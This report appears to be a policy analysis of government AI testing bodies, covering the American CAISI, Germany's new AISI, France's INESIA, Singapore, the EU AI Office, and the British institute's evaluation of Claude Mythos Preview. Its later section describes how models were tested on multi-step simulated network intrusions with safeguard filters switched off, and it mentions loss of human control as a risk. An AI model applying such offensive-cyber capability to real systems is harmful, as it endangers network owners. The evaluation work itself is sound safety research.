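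| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading models | DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the closest American model |

The figures for Kimi come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and those for the newer DeepSeek model come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The finding on cost is some evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome results, since Lutnick had told the public that DeepSeek trailed far behind and the 2025 report had found its models more expensive.

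The eight-month figure depends on a method borrowed from school examinations. The centre assumes that a model with ability score θ has a 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty score δ, and finds the scores that best fit the results. On the published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 had an 80% chance, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 24% chance.

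DeepSeek's report had rated its model roughly level with American ones released two months earlier. The centre and DeepSeek disagree mostly about which tests to count. DeepSeek's model was almost as good as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it did much worse on hacking challenges, abstract puzzles and a private test of translating software between programming languages. The centre gave five subjects equal weight. Hacking and abstract puzzles had one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks account for two-fifths of the weight. The centre had also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

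Different weights could produce a different lag. But the centre said it had fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it published the formula. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Good measurement agencies work this way, and it lets sceptics dispute the number instead of guessing at the centre's motives.

The choice of what to publish is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The government ordered reports on Chinese models, while the centre's agreements keep much of its work on unreleased American ones confidential. Before 2025, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of American models. An accurate report of a Chinese model's bad result is weak evidence that the centre would publish an equally bad result for an American one.

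### Closer to the White House

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to an official, everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. If so, his departure does not suggest a quarrel, but it still left the centre without a permanent head. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since done both jobs. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, which gives scientists some reason to respect him, but he also has a much larger agency to run.

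The Commerce Department had begun to share control by then. According to a report in The Information, relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre around April 2026, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An official blamed poor coordination with the department. That is plausible, since a warning about a dangerous model may need a quick decision from the president. But the move also bypasses the agency whose neutrality was the main argument for putting the institute there.

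The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). NIST's usual procedure would not have produced this framework. The centre has a role in tests under the framework, even though the public could not read the rules. Earlier in the year, the centre had invited public comments on how to make evaluations transparent.

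On 29 September Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The accord is voluntary, though it describes itself as "morally binding". Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) says companies are to monitor their models during training and use, commission independent assessments, and set up board committees to receive the auditors' reports.

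Under this arrangement, companies choose their own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. A government institute could have repeated a random sample of the auditors' tests, as engineers did in Gujarat after the reform. The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises, and it has announced no connection between the new audit system and the public body that knows how to test models.

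### Separating the host from the government

The timing of each problem helps show whether NIST was a poor choice of host or a good one that Trump spoiled. The change of government can't have caused weaknesses that were present before January 2025, but it may have caused those that appeared only afterwards.

| Quality | What the institute got from NIST | Before January 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
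| Neutrality | A reputation for serving no company or party | Some staff feared one appointment would harm it | Duties include promoting American technology |
| Open procedure | Consortium and public comment | Congress questioned its grants | Guidance still open; testing framework unpublished |
| Measurement skill | Statistical experience | Still building its tests | Detailed methods in published evaluations |
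| Ability to hire | A respected name | Staff dispute over Christiano | No permanent director; pay still a problem |
| Money | Premises and support | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Political protection | Custom, with little law | Untested | White House removed a director and shares control |
| Foreign recognition | A worldwide reputation in standards | Foreign members and partners | Still cooperates abroad, but seeks American "dominance" in standards |

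Low funding and the difficulty of fitting AI researchers into an older organisation came before the change of government, while the removal of Burns and the shift towards competition with China came after it. The cause of the renaming is less clear, because the British government also renamed its institute in 2025, with no change of party that year. Both governments wanted to talk less about safety and more about security or innovation, so the institute's place inside NIST and the American election can't fully explain the new name.

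After the change of government, the AI Action Plan also directed NIST itself to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework that companies such as AMD had used. A century of respected work did not stop politicians from editing NIST's publications, so the institute, as its newest division, could hardly expect more protection. Carpenter's theory that a strong reputation deters interference looks too optimistic here. It may hold only where the people who respect an agency are ready to make trouble for those who overrule it, and few voters follow the wording of a technical framework.

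Being inside NIST may still have saved the institute from closure. A free-standing office that Biden had created to work on "AI safety" would have been an easy target for a president who had just revoked Biden's order. As part of a standards agency, the institute could drop the word "safety" and continue much of the same testing. Both parties are used to the government measuring things, and the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously. This is only an inference, and the administration might have kept a testing body for its contest with China even if the institute had been outside NIST.

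Foreign recognition is the hardest item to judge. The centre has a memorandum with the British institute, and NIST lists recent joint work with it and with an international network of similar bodies. Partners may value the centre's access to American developers enough to cooperate with it under any name. They have more reason to hesitate over a shared standard, because the centre's published duties include ensuring American dominance of international standards. In 2013 foreign cryptographers learned from reports on leaked documents that the National Security Agency had apparently weakened a NIST standard it helped write.

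Repair took years then, but NIST controlled its own response and could withdraw the faulty generator, and outsiders could inspect its replacement. The centre can't publish the White House's framework or end a reporting line to the president's staff on its own. Its scientists can keep describing their methods carefully, which should preserve some respect among specialists, but only elected politicians can restore its distance from politics.

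*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised closer oversight of technology companies. They could take up the bill to make the centre permanent. Permanent status and a larger budget would help the centre hire, but neither would have kept Burns in his job or made the centre publish its results. For that, the law would also have to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings about American models, delaying publication while a fault is still dangerous.

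## Case reports: institutes assembled from existing agencies

Germany built its AI safety institute from two existing authorities. The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, and AISI Deutschland started work in Berlin twelve weeks later, on 31 August. Its first staff and facilities come from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. The institute opened without a ceremony or a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

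Germany set up its institute in twelve weeks with staff who already worked for the state. The industry association Bitkom notes in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* that Britain's taskforce had recruited leading researchers within eleven weeks.

The government was in a hurry partly because it had started late. Germany had endorsed an international statement in favour of such institutes in May 2024, but it took another two years to decide on an institute of its own. Fox and Leicht (2025), of the German think tank Kira Center, complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that by March 2025 Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network. They doubted that Germany could rely on British or American findings, because foreign institutes might not share them in time and would want a German counterpart with the expertise to understand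 them.

### What the two agencies bring

In the new institute, the BSI handles security and BNetzA handles safety. dpa-AFX explains security as protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. Safety covers unintended errors, such as a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late or a medical system that overlooks a tumour. In June the same news agency gave a more everyday example of a safety problem, a system that suggests a horror film to someone who wants a children's film (Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*).

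The British testers focus mostly on dangers other than these. A model that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen has made no unintended error in this sense, so the case would presumably go to the BSI, whose experts specialize in computers. A model that escapes human control doesn't fit either description neatly. For biology, the AI institute could borrow staff from the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency, which has a high-security laboratory in Berlin but so far is not part of the core.

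The BSI has some relevant experience. In November 2025, its branch on the university campus in Saarbrücken had about 30 staff and two AI units, according to a BSI official's presentation, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025). One unit worked on the security of AI and the other on assessment methods and consumer protection. This is a small base for an institute that ministers compare with a British one of at least 200 people.

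The BSI's independence is weaker than its expertise. It answers to the interior ministry, and in October 2022 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, removed its president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme accused him of being too close to an association with links to Russia. A later inquiry found no grounds for disciplinary action. The same ministry oversees police and intelligence services that sometimes exploit software flaws, while the BSI's job is to get them fixed. A developer could reasonably ask whether the BSI or those services would hear first about a weakness in its safeguards. The National Security Agency's part in the American random-number standard raised the same worry.

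BNetzA has more legal protection, at least in energy. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had given the agency too little freedom from the government in setting network charges, and Germany later changed the law. But this won't do much to protect a tester whom BNetzA lends to an institute controlled by two ministries.

### Testers on loan from regulators

The institute has no regulatory duties, as the BSI has said explicitly, but its parent agencies do. The BSI can enforce rules on information security, and a law of 22 July 2026 made BNetzA the centre of German enforcement of the EU's AI Act (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)).

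Pralle and colleagues describe how this could discourage developers from volunteering models for testing. Suppose a company voluntarily lets the institute test an unreleased model, and a tester from BNetzA finds that the safeguards fail. BNetzA can ask the European Commission to use its powers over the developer where that would help BNetzA do its job. If the Commission then finds a breach of the AI Act, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

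The institute's provisional form makes this worse. The government calls it a "virtual" institution and has not yet given it its own legal form, so an existing authority would presumably have to sign any agreement with a developer. The developer would then be giving its secrets to the same bodies it was worried about.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings about advanced AI and withhold anything about a particular developer. This is hard to apply to people on loan, since a tester who goes back to BNetzA can't forget what she has seen. The institute could keep returning testers away from enforcement work for a year or two. Parliament could also forbid regulators to use what a developer had given the institute voluntarily, much as American courts can't admit the transport safety board's reports in lawsuits for damages. A regulator that discovered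 the same fault would then need records to prove it had done so independently. Hiring separate staff would be simpler, but Germany would lose the time it saved by borrowing testers.

A strict separation would also have a drawback. If the institute could never pass on a developer's name, it might know of a danger but be unable to report it to an authority that could act. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026), an international relations scholar at the University of Birmingham, worries that the institute will produce impressive research that changes nothing. He wants Germany to settle which authority can demand a correction after a serious finding, and when the institute must bring in the BSI, BNetzA or the EU's AI Office.

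A narrow exception that developers know about in advance could meet both concerns. For example, the institute might give the developer the first chance to fix a serious fault and alert a regulator only if the developer missed a deadline. Developers could weigh that risk before handing over a model, and would probably worry more about an unwritten exception.

No direct evidence shows that Germany has lost access to any model because there are regulators in the institute's core. The government had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, but that was before the institute existed. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a summary of government answers to members of parliament, reports that in late October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had still not tested it. The British institute, which has no regulatory duties, was also waiting for new models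 that autumn because of American objections. American developers have signed agreements with a tester whose parent department controls their exports.

Powers that a government holds in reserve may encourage companies to cooperate. Germany has fewer such powers than the United States because the leading developers are not based there, so it probably depends more on their goodwill. In early November, a German government task force named secure access to the world's leading models as an aim and proposed working more closely with France and Canada (Presse Augsburg's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*). This access may be meant as much for German companies that want to use the models as for officials who want to test them.

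Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, told *Der Spiegel* that all the big AI developers, American and Chinese, paid far too little attention to security. She wanted rules that went beyond voluntary promises, and a body to check that companies kept them (Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*). This was reasonable for the head of a cybersecurity agency to say after a summer in which AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies. Her remarks have not reassured AI companies' lawyers, though they may reassure members of the public who fear that the institute will be too polite. They are a fairly weak signal of credibility because she risked little by making them. Her agency had little access to lose, and the companies she criticised were foreign.

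### National security or society

Bitkom wants the institute to study only how advanced models affect Germany's national security and sovereignty. The subjects it lists are hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and mass manipulation. It would leave employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Bitkom argues that a team that keeps to its core tasks can more easily protect its technical reputation and resist political capture. For the same reason, it does not want the institute to work on industrial competitiveness or building data centres.

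Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the global technology firms, and many of them would be happy with a public tester that ignored consumers and employees. But self-interest can't fully explain Bitkom's preference for a narrow remit, because Fox and Leicht had proposed a similar one from a think tank a year earlier. They wanted the institute to give the state national security expertise it lacked, without duplicating European regulation.

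According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider remit that includes privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. In his reading, Bitkom wants a specialist laboratory, while the DFKI researchers want a public body that examines how AI affects people and institutions across society. A strong argument for the DFKI researchers' view is that an unfair hiring program harms applicants today, whereas some of the dangers on Bitkom's list have not yet happened.

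A wider remit would give the public more reason to care about the institute, since people are far more likely to apply for a job than to encounter a biological weapon. It would probably also make developers more nervous, because the AI Act treats many uses of AI in hiring, public services and policing as high-risk, and the institute would be studying the same products that BNetzA helps to police. The institute would need lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers, and it has not yet shown that it can recruit engineers.

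*Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobbying notice from the KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, calls for an institute that prepares the country for AI-assisted cyber-attacks. The association also wants Europe to develop its own tools for detecting and stopping them. TÜV-Verband wants models tested before they enter the market, with machine-safety specialists taking part whenever an AI system controls a machine. Both associations have members who could sell these services.

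The government has been moving beyond cybersecurity without saying how far it will go. In August it gave the institute the job of assessing AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and promised that businesses and civil society would hear about findings relevant to their security. The digital ministry expects to add more subjects in a second phase. Pralle and colleagues think this uncertainty is harmful, because a developer has to decide now whether to trust a body that might later move towards regulation.

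They also raise the question of which models to test. The AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk would leave out some specialised systems, such as models trained on genetic sequences that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Including these systems makes sense for a security institute, although a small staff could soon have too many models to test.

Studying opportunities brings the institute closer to promoting AI. At the government's digital summit in November, Merz called security and trust a considerable advantage for Germany as a business location, and said this was why the government had created the institute (Presse Augsburg's *Digitalgipfel*). The digital ministry, one of the two ministries in charge of the institute, also leads the task force, which wants at least 80% of large companies to use AI by 2030. A warning about a popular model could make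 that target harder to reach.

### An authority or a company

Bitkom, Fox and Leicht all want the permanent institute to be a GmbH (limited liability company) owned solely by the federal government. Pralle and colleagues also consider this a promising option. Their model is SPRIND, a federal company that funds risky inventions and has had its own law since 2023.

The main attraction is pay. German budget rules normally forbid bodies that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. The SPRIND law lets the company decide when it has compelling reasons to pay more, so it can quickly make a candidate a firm offer. The British institute's top rate for specialists, £145,000, is about €167,000 at the exchange rate implied by Bitkom's figures. A German institute would find it hard to match that under the ordinary rules.

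SPRIND can also carry over up to 30% of its yearly federal allocation and use it for other approved purposes. An institute with €75 million a year could carry over up to €22.5 million under the same rule. If a developer postponed a model's release from November to February, the institute could keep the money to test it.

Parliament would have to grant a company these freedoms by law, as it did for SPRIND. It is unclear whether Parliament could give the same freedoms to an ordinary authority.

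A GmbH would not necessarily be independent either. As the only shareholder, the government would appoint the managing director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. These rights would keep the company democratically accountable, as Pralle and colleagues say, but they would also allow a minister to interfere. German company law normally lets owners dismiss a managing director at any time, which scores zero on the dismissal item in Gilardi's index. The company's founding documents could require a serious reason for dismissal and rule out instructions about individual findings. Without such clauses, the institute might be able to hire excellent scientists but have trouble publishing their findings.

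Supporters of the institute have put different prices on it:

| Proposal or comparison | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bitkom, first two years together | At least €100 million |
| Bitkom, each year after that | At least €75 million |
| Fox and Leicht, each year | About €60 million |
| British institute, current yearly budget in Bitkom's conversion | Over €76 million |

Bitkom's plan would cost at least €325 million over five years. Bitkom wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute hires people with strong technical reputations. This would keep taxpayers from paying for an institute without staff, but a well-known scientist may not accept the job until the money is secure. Bitkom would begin by recruiting a technical head of international standing, who could then attract a founding team. The government would probably have to guarantee that person's budget before anyone else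 signed a contract.

On 27 October the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding (Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026)). The news agency's report on the launch quotes two ministers and Plattner but names no director. On 13 November the opposition Greens asked parliament to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body, and parliament sent the motion to its committees (Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026)).

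Outsiders may find it hard to see how much funding the institute gets. The German digital-rights site Netzpolitik, in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, found that only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's 2027 budget were clearly about AI. The government has also announced up to €250 million for "secure" AI, but that money is for an AI platform services contract, not the institute.

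The lack of a director may be more damaging than the lack of a legal form. Scientists and developers can judge a director's record immediately, but they will need years to judge the institute's. Until someone takes the job, they can only go by the reputations of the BSI and BNetzA.

### Berlin for now

The government chose Berlin for the institute's first phase but seems to have left the permanent site open. In early September Wählisch still described Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken as rivals to host the institute.

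| City | Main argument for it |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Close to the federal ministries; a large AI industry; easier to recruit for |
| Munich | Technology companies and research |
| Darmstadt | Engineering and cybersecurity |
| Saarbrücken | A university, DFKI, the CISPA cybersecurity centre, two Max Planck Institutes, and branches of both the BSI and BNetzA |

Saarbrücken ran the most determined campaign. Anke Rehlinger, the head of the Saarland's government, offered to pay the institute's rent for a time, and her conservative opponents in the state parliament supported the bid. Germany traditionally spreads its federal institutions around the country, and the Saarland wants to replace its old industries with technology. After Berlin won the first phase, the state's economy minister said he would have preferred one decision on the whole institute, based strictly on the merits, and that the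 Saarland would try again.

The case for Berlin depends on what the institute is for. If it mostly briefs ministers, sometimes at short notice and with classified material, it helps to have its staff nearby. The government gave similar reasons for moving the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin. If the institute mostly tests models, Saarbrücken is a stronger candidate than its size suggests, because a good part of the BSI's experience with AI is already there.

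Being in Berlin also puts the institute close to ministers and nearly 500 kilometres from Bonn, where its parent agencies, the BSI and BNetzA, have their headquarters. Britain's budget forecasters moved out of the Treasury building to look more independent of ministers, and Germany has done roughly the opposite. Still, a separate address may help the institute develop habits different from those of its parent agencies.

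Leaving the permanent site open is probably worse for recruitment than choosing either Berlin or Saarbrücken. A researcher with children at school will hesitate to move to Berlin for an institute that may leave for Saarbrücken. A second contest would also encourage people to suspect that party politics had decided the outcome, especially if the winning state offered money.

### Copying Britain

The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named the British institute as a model on the day of the council's decision. Bitkom wants Germany to follow the British model as closely as possible and create a kind of high-performance start-up inside the government. Governments that set up independent regulators in earlier decades also tended to copy their neighbours.

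Germany has so far copied the parts of the British institute that were easiest to copy: the initials AISI, an office in the capital and a mandate without regulatory powers. It has promised "world-class" experts, but it does not yet have the high salaries, the team of well-known recruits or an equivalent of Ian Hogarth, who could vouch for the British institute to people in the industry. Bitkom points out that the British prime minister of the time helped to recruit the first leading scientists himself, and asks for the same commitment in Germany. Chancellor Merz has praised the institute in a speech, but persuading a researcher to turn down a job at OpenAI would take more of his time.

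The initials may still be useful. Foreign officials who hear of an "AISI" know roughly what it does and whom to put in touch with it. In August the digital ministry said that the Germans were already talking to their British and French counterparts and to the AI Office. But the name also invites comparison with the British institute, which the German one can't match yet. If its first report is thin, scientists will probably judge it against several years of British work rather than against what two borrowed teams could do in a few months.

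Copying the British institute also means copying its weaknesses, above all its lack of a statute. Germans who admire its speed and salaries have mostly paid less attention to this. Wählisch, an exception, took the American institute's change of name and mission as a warning, and recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

### France, Singapore and Brussels

Other governments that started from existing bodies made different compromises.

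| Institute | Speed | Identity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Deutschland | Opened twelve weeks after the decision | Its own name, but borrowed staff | No regulatory duties; two ministries in charge |
| INESIA, France | No new legal body to set up | One name for four older bodies | Depends on the protections its members already have |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Took over a research centre that was two years old | A second title for the centre | A university hosts it; public agencies fund it |
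| EU AI Office | Began with existing Commission staff | People know it as a regulator | Can demand information from developers; belongs to the Commission |

France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It joins Inria and LNE, the two bodies behind France's earlier evaluation centre, with the national cybersecurity agency and a government office that gives technical help to digital regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and security coordinates them. France did not create a separate legal entity, so it avoided the argument Germany had about authorities and companies.

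The French arrangement suits audiences that already know INESIA's members. An engineer who respects Inria can respect its tests regardless of INESIA's reputation. But a developer that wants to hand over a model has to find out which of the four members will hold it and who will see the results. INESIA can benefit from the reputations of all four, but if one makes a serious mistake, the other three can be blamed too, and outsiders may disagree about whether INESIA or the member is responsible. One of the four also helps regulators, so France has a mild form of the German problem.

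Singapore made an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national AI safety institute. The centre already had researchers at work, and a university laboratory looks less threatening to a developer than a regulator's office. It also did useful work that larger institutes had neglected, helping to lead international tests of how models behave in languages such as Malay and Telugu. Part of its money comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, so a sceptic could ask how freely the centre would criticise a company that the authority was trying to attract. Few people outside the field are likely to know that the centre and the institute are the same organisation.

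The EU's AI Office combines testing and enforcement, which most German proposals would keep separate. It began in 2024 with staff from the European Commission's existing AI units. If the information a developer supplies doesn't show whether a general-purpose model complies with the AI Act, the office can evaluate the model and demand access to it through an API or to its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The office therefore has less reason than an institute that relies on voluntary access to soften a report in the hope of seeing the next model.

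These powers are too new to judge. The Commission could use them against developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, so the EU's difficulty in getting models for cybersecurity tests that June shows little about whether legal powers work. Also in June, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA would not comment, according to The Decoder. If the report was right, a European body without the AI Office's powers over developers was about to get the model first, which would support the German view that companies prefer to deal with a body that can't fine them.

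The AI Office also has gaps that a national institute can fill. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so Fox and Leicht thought Germany could not leave it to Brussels. They also noted that the office's role as a regulator made its position in the international network awkward. A British tester who tells a European colleague in confidence about a model's weakness may be telling someone who will later investigate the developer.

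Enforcement exposes the office's tests to scrutiny that voluntary institutes rarely face. A developer can challenge a fine before the European Court of Justice, and its lawyers will look for every weakness in the evaluation behind the fine. Engineers who expect this have a strong reason to record their methods carefully and claim no more than they can prove. AISI Deutschland can't fine anyone, so nobody is likely to challenge its tests in court, and it will have to find others willing to check them.

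## The institutes' published work: access, accuracy and mistakes

The British institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it feared that people could use it to find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Indian Express, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

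### The Mythos evaluation

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of test. The first is a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many computers.

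The institute therefore also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had given the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the result doesn't show what it would do unprompted.

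Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, tested a month later, finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a stronger sign of progress because no model had completed it before.

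The testers explained how their method could understate or overstate the model's abilities. They limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get better results. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

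It was just as careful about the model's failure in April to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the testers did not conclude that it was bad at attacking the equipment itself.

This caution probably helped the institute's credibility, because people who disagreed about Anthropic could all use its results. Security experts widely cited them as evidence of what the model could do, while Quinn, a technology journalist, used them to argue that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled.

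Some sceptics still doubted that Mythos was unusually dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But the institute's claim was about ability under test conditions. The lack of a catastrophe might be due to safeguards, good defences or attackers who had not yet learned to use the model.

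It is harder to find out who acted on the evaluation. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep detailed logs, and referred them to a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Companies that follow such advice rarely say publicly why they did so. Anthropic had decided to keep the model from the public before the institute published anything, so the published report can't have prompted that decision.

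The institute's estimates of how fast models are improving have been less reliable than its descriptions of individual models. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times, so a minister who had planned for the first figure would have prepared for less than half the growth implied by the second.

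The institute publicly corrected itself within three months. It also said it did not know whether the latest results were a new trend or a single jump. Ministers can reasonably trust its account of what a model did in a test while treating its forecasts as provisional.

### The promises of 2023

The Mythos evaluation depended on Anthropic's permission, and developers have not always given it. Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute access to their latest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had since not provided the access the British institute had requested.

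They also objected that a developer could let the institute test one version of a model and then release another. Even small changes can affect a model's behaviour or override its safeguards. Another objection was that testers couldn't examine a model's training data, which made it hard to tell whether the model might have dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to a drug company setting the standards for its own trials while the regulator cannot refuse approval. It wanted a law that would compel developers to provide models and training data, and would let public bodies block the release of unsafe products. Developers would have to accept these conditions to operate in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. Effective regulation might cost more than £100 million a year, some of which could come from fees on the industry.

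The comparison with medicine is only partly convincing. A test can be useful even if nobody can stop a release, because the developer may fix any faults the test reveals or a hospital may decide not to buy the product. But a voluntary tester can't insist on seeing the version the public will use. An easy partial remedy would be for the institute to publish an exact identifier for the version it tested, and for the developer to state whether it had changed anything since.

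The access the institute does get is now deeper than an ordinary customer's. Developers let it switch off some of the filters that stop people from misusing a model, so that it can measure the model's full abilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

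### The dispute of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, the American government had become a bigger threat to British access to AI models than reluctant companies. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep a new model from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the model for every customer because it would have been difficult to work out who was American, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In July, researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A parliamentary committee published a similar warning a day later.

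The warnings soon looked justified. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked them to withhold new models from British testers (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days.

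An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Britain tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American agencies had already finished with the model. UK officials instead told the Financial Times that they saw the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Both explanations may be true, since a company that wants to limit access for commercial reasons may welcome a request from the White House.

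Seventeen days is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks. If a model went on sale on 22 September and British testers had to wait until 11 October, they could still warn its users, but they could not help the developer fix a fault before the launch.

The institute was fairly open about the first refusal. Its director, De Zoete, acknowledged in his letter to MPs that it had not received Mythos 5.1. The government was vaguer about whether the institute had lost access more widely. Ministers never confirmed that it had, and Narayan's October announcement named only one of the models under test. The institute could avoid this uncertainty by publishing a list of the models it requested, with the dates of each request and of access. Such a list might embarrass a developer, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate.

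### A law or a relationship

The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks more highly of the British testers than it did in 2024, but it is still critical of the voluntary system. In July 2026 it reported that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when it found harm. In 2024 it had wanted the AI Security Institute itself to have such powers, alongside existing regulators. A separate regulator might let the testers keep their good relations with developers, which many of the German institute's supporters also want.

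De Zoete's letter to MPs in September responds to the same objection that the Ada Lovelace Institute raised. He argued that the government institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. This is a more modest claim than saying that it could test every important model. The letter also shows why the institute might not want to demand legal powers in public, since a director who relies on companies' trust has to consider how they would react.

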